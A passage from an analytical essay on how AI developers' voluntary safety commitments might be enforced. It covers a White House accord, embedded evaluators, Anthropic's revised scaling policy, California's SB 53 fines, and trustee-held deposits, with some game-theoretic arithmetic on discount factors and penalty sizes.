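| White House accord | An outside auditor or a committee of the company's board | Criticism |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | A report, then criticism |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic's staff and readers of its risk reports | Criticism, and possibly a fine under state law |

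President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. He also promised to appoint an overseer, but without the power to impose a penalty, that person could do little beyond publicising a breach.

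The evaluator pledges follow from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents as they happen. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. As a next step, Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that can break into software on its own would have to pass certain safety checks before the company developed it further.

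Evaluators could make cooperation easier even if they can't punish anyone. If they cut the time it takes to detect a breach from four rounds to one, the discount factor needed for cooperation falls from 0.84 to 0.5. This works only if rivals hear about the breach. An evaluator that passed on details of a competitor's release plans could create an antitrust problem, so it might be safer to report only whether the company had kept its promise. A company can also end the arrangement, which would look suspicious but has no further consequence under the pledges.

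A developer can easily change a promise instead of breaking it, as Anthropic did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the version introduced in February no longer requires a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

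The change makes sense for a company that fears being the only one to stop. But if every developer adopted the same exception, at most one company at a time would have to pause, and only if it were well ahead of all the others. A promise to pause if named competitors also paused would bind more companies, and an outsider could check it more easily than the size of a lead.

State law adds a small penalty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic publishes a separate framework to comply with this law, so breaking a promise that appears only in its scaling policy may not violate it. Developers can also revise their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons. If skipping a test is worth $100 million to a developer, a $1 million fine won't deter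 it, even if it is certain to be caught.

Developers could attach a larger penalty to their own promises. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests that a developer might commit to a norm by deliberately creating an incentive for itself to follow it. A developer could, for example, place a deposit with an independent trustee, who would give it to charity if an auditor confirmed a breach. If a breach would gain the developer $100 million and had a 50 percent chance of being detected, the deposit would have to be $200 million to offset the gain. At 5 percent interest, tying up that much money would cost the developer $10 million a year.

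A deposit avoids several problems of joint punishment. No competitor has to pay for enforcement, and none profits from a false accusation. Each developer can sign its own contract with the trustee, so nobody has to organise a boycott. But a developer that makes a deposit alone accepts a risk that its competitors don't, so it would probably insist that they make deposits too. The developers would then need to show that their agreement to be careful was not an agreement to limit competition.
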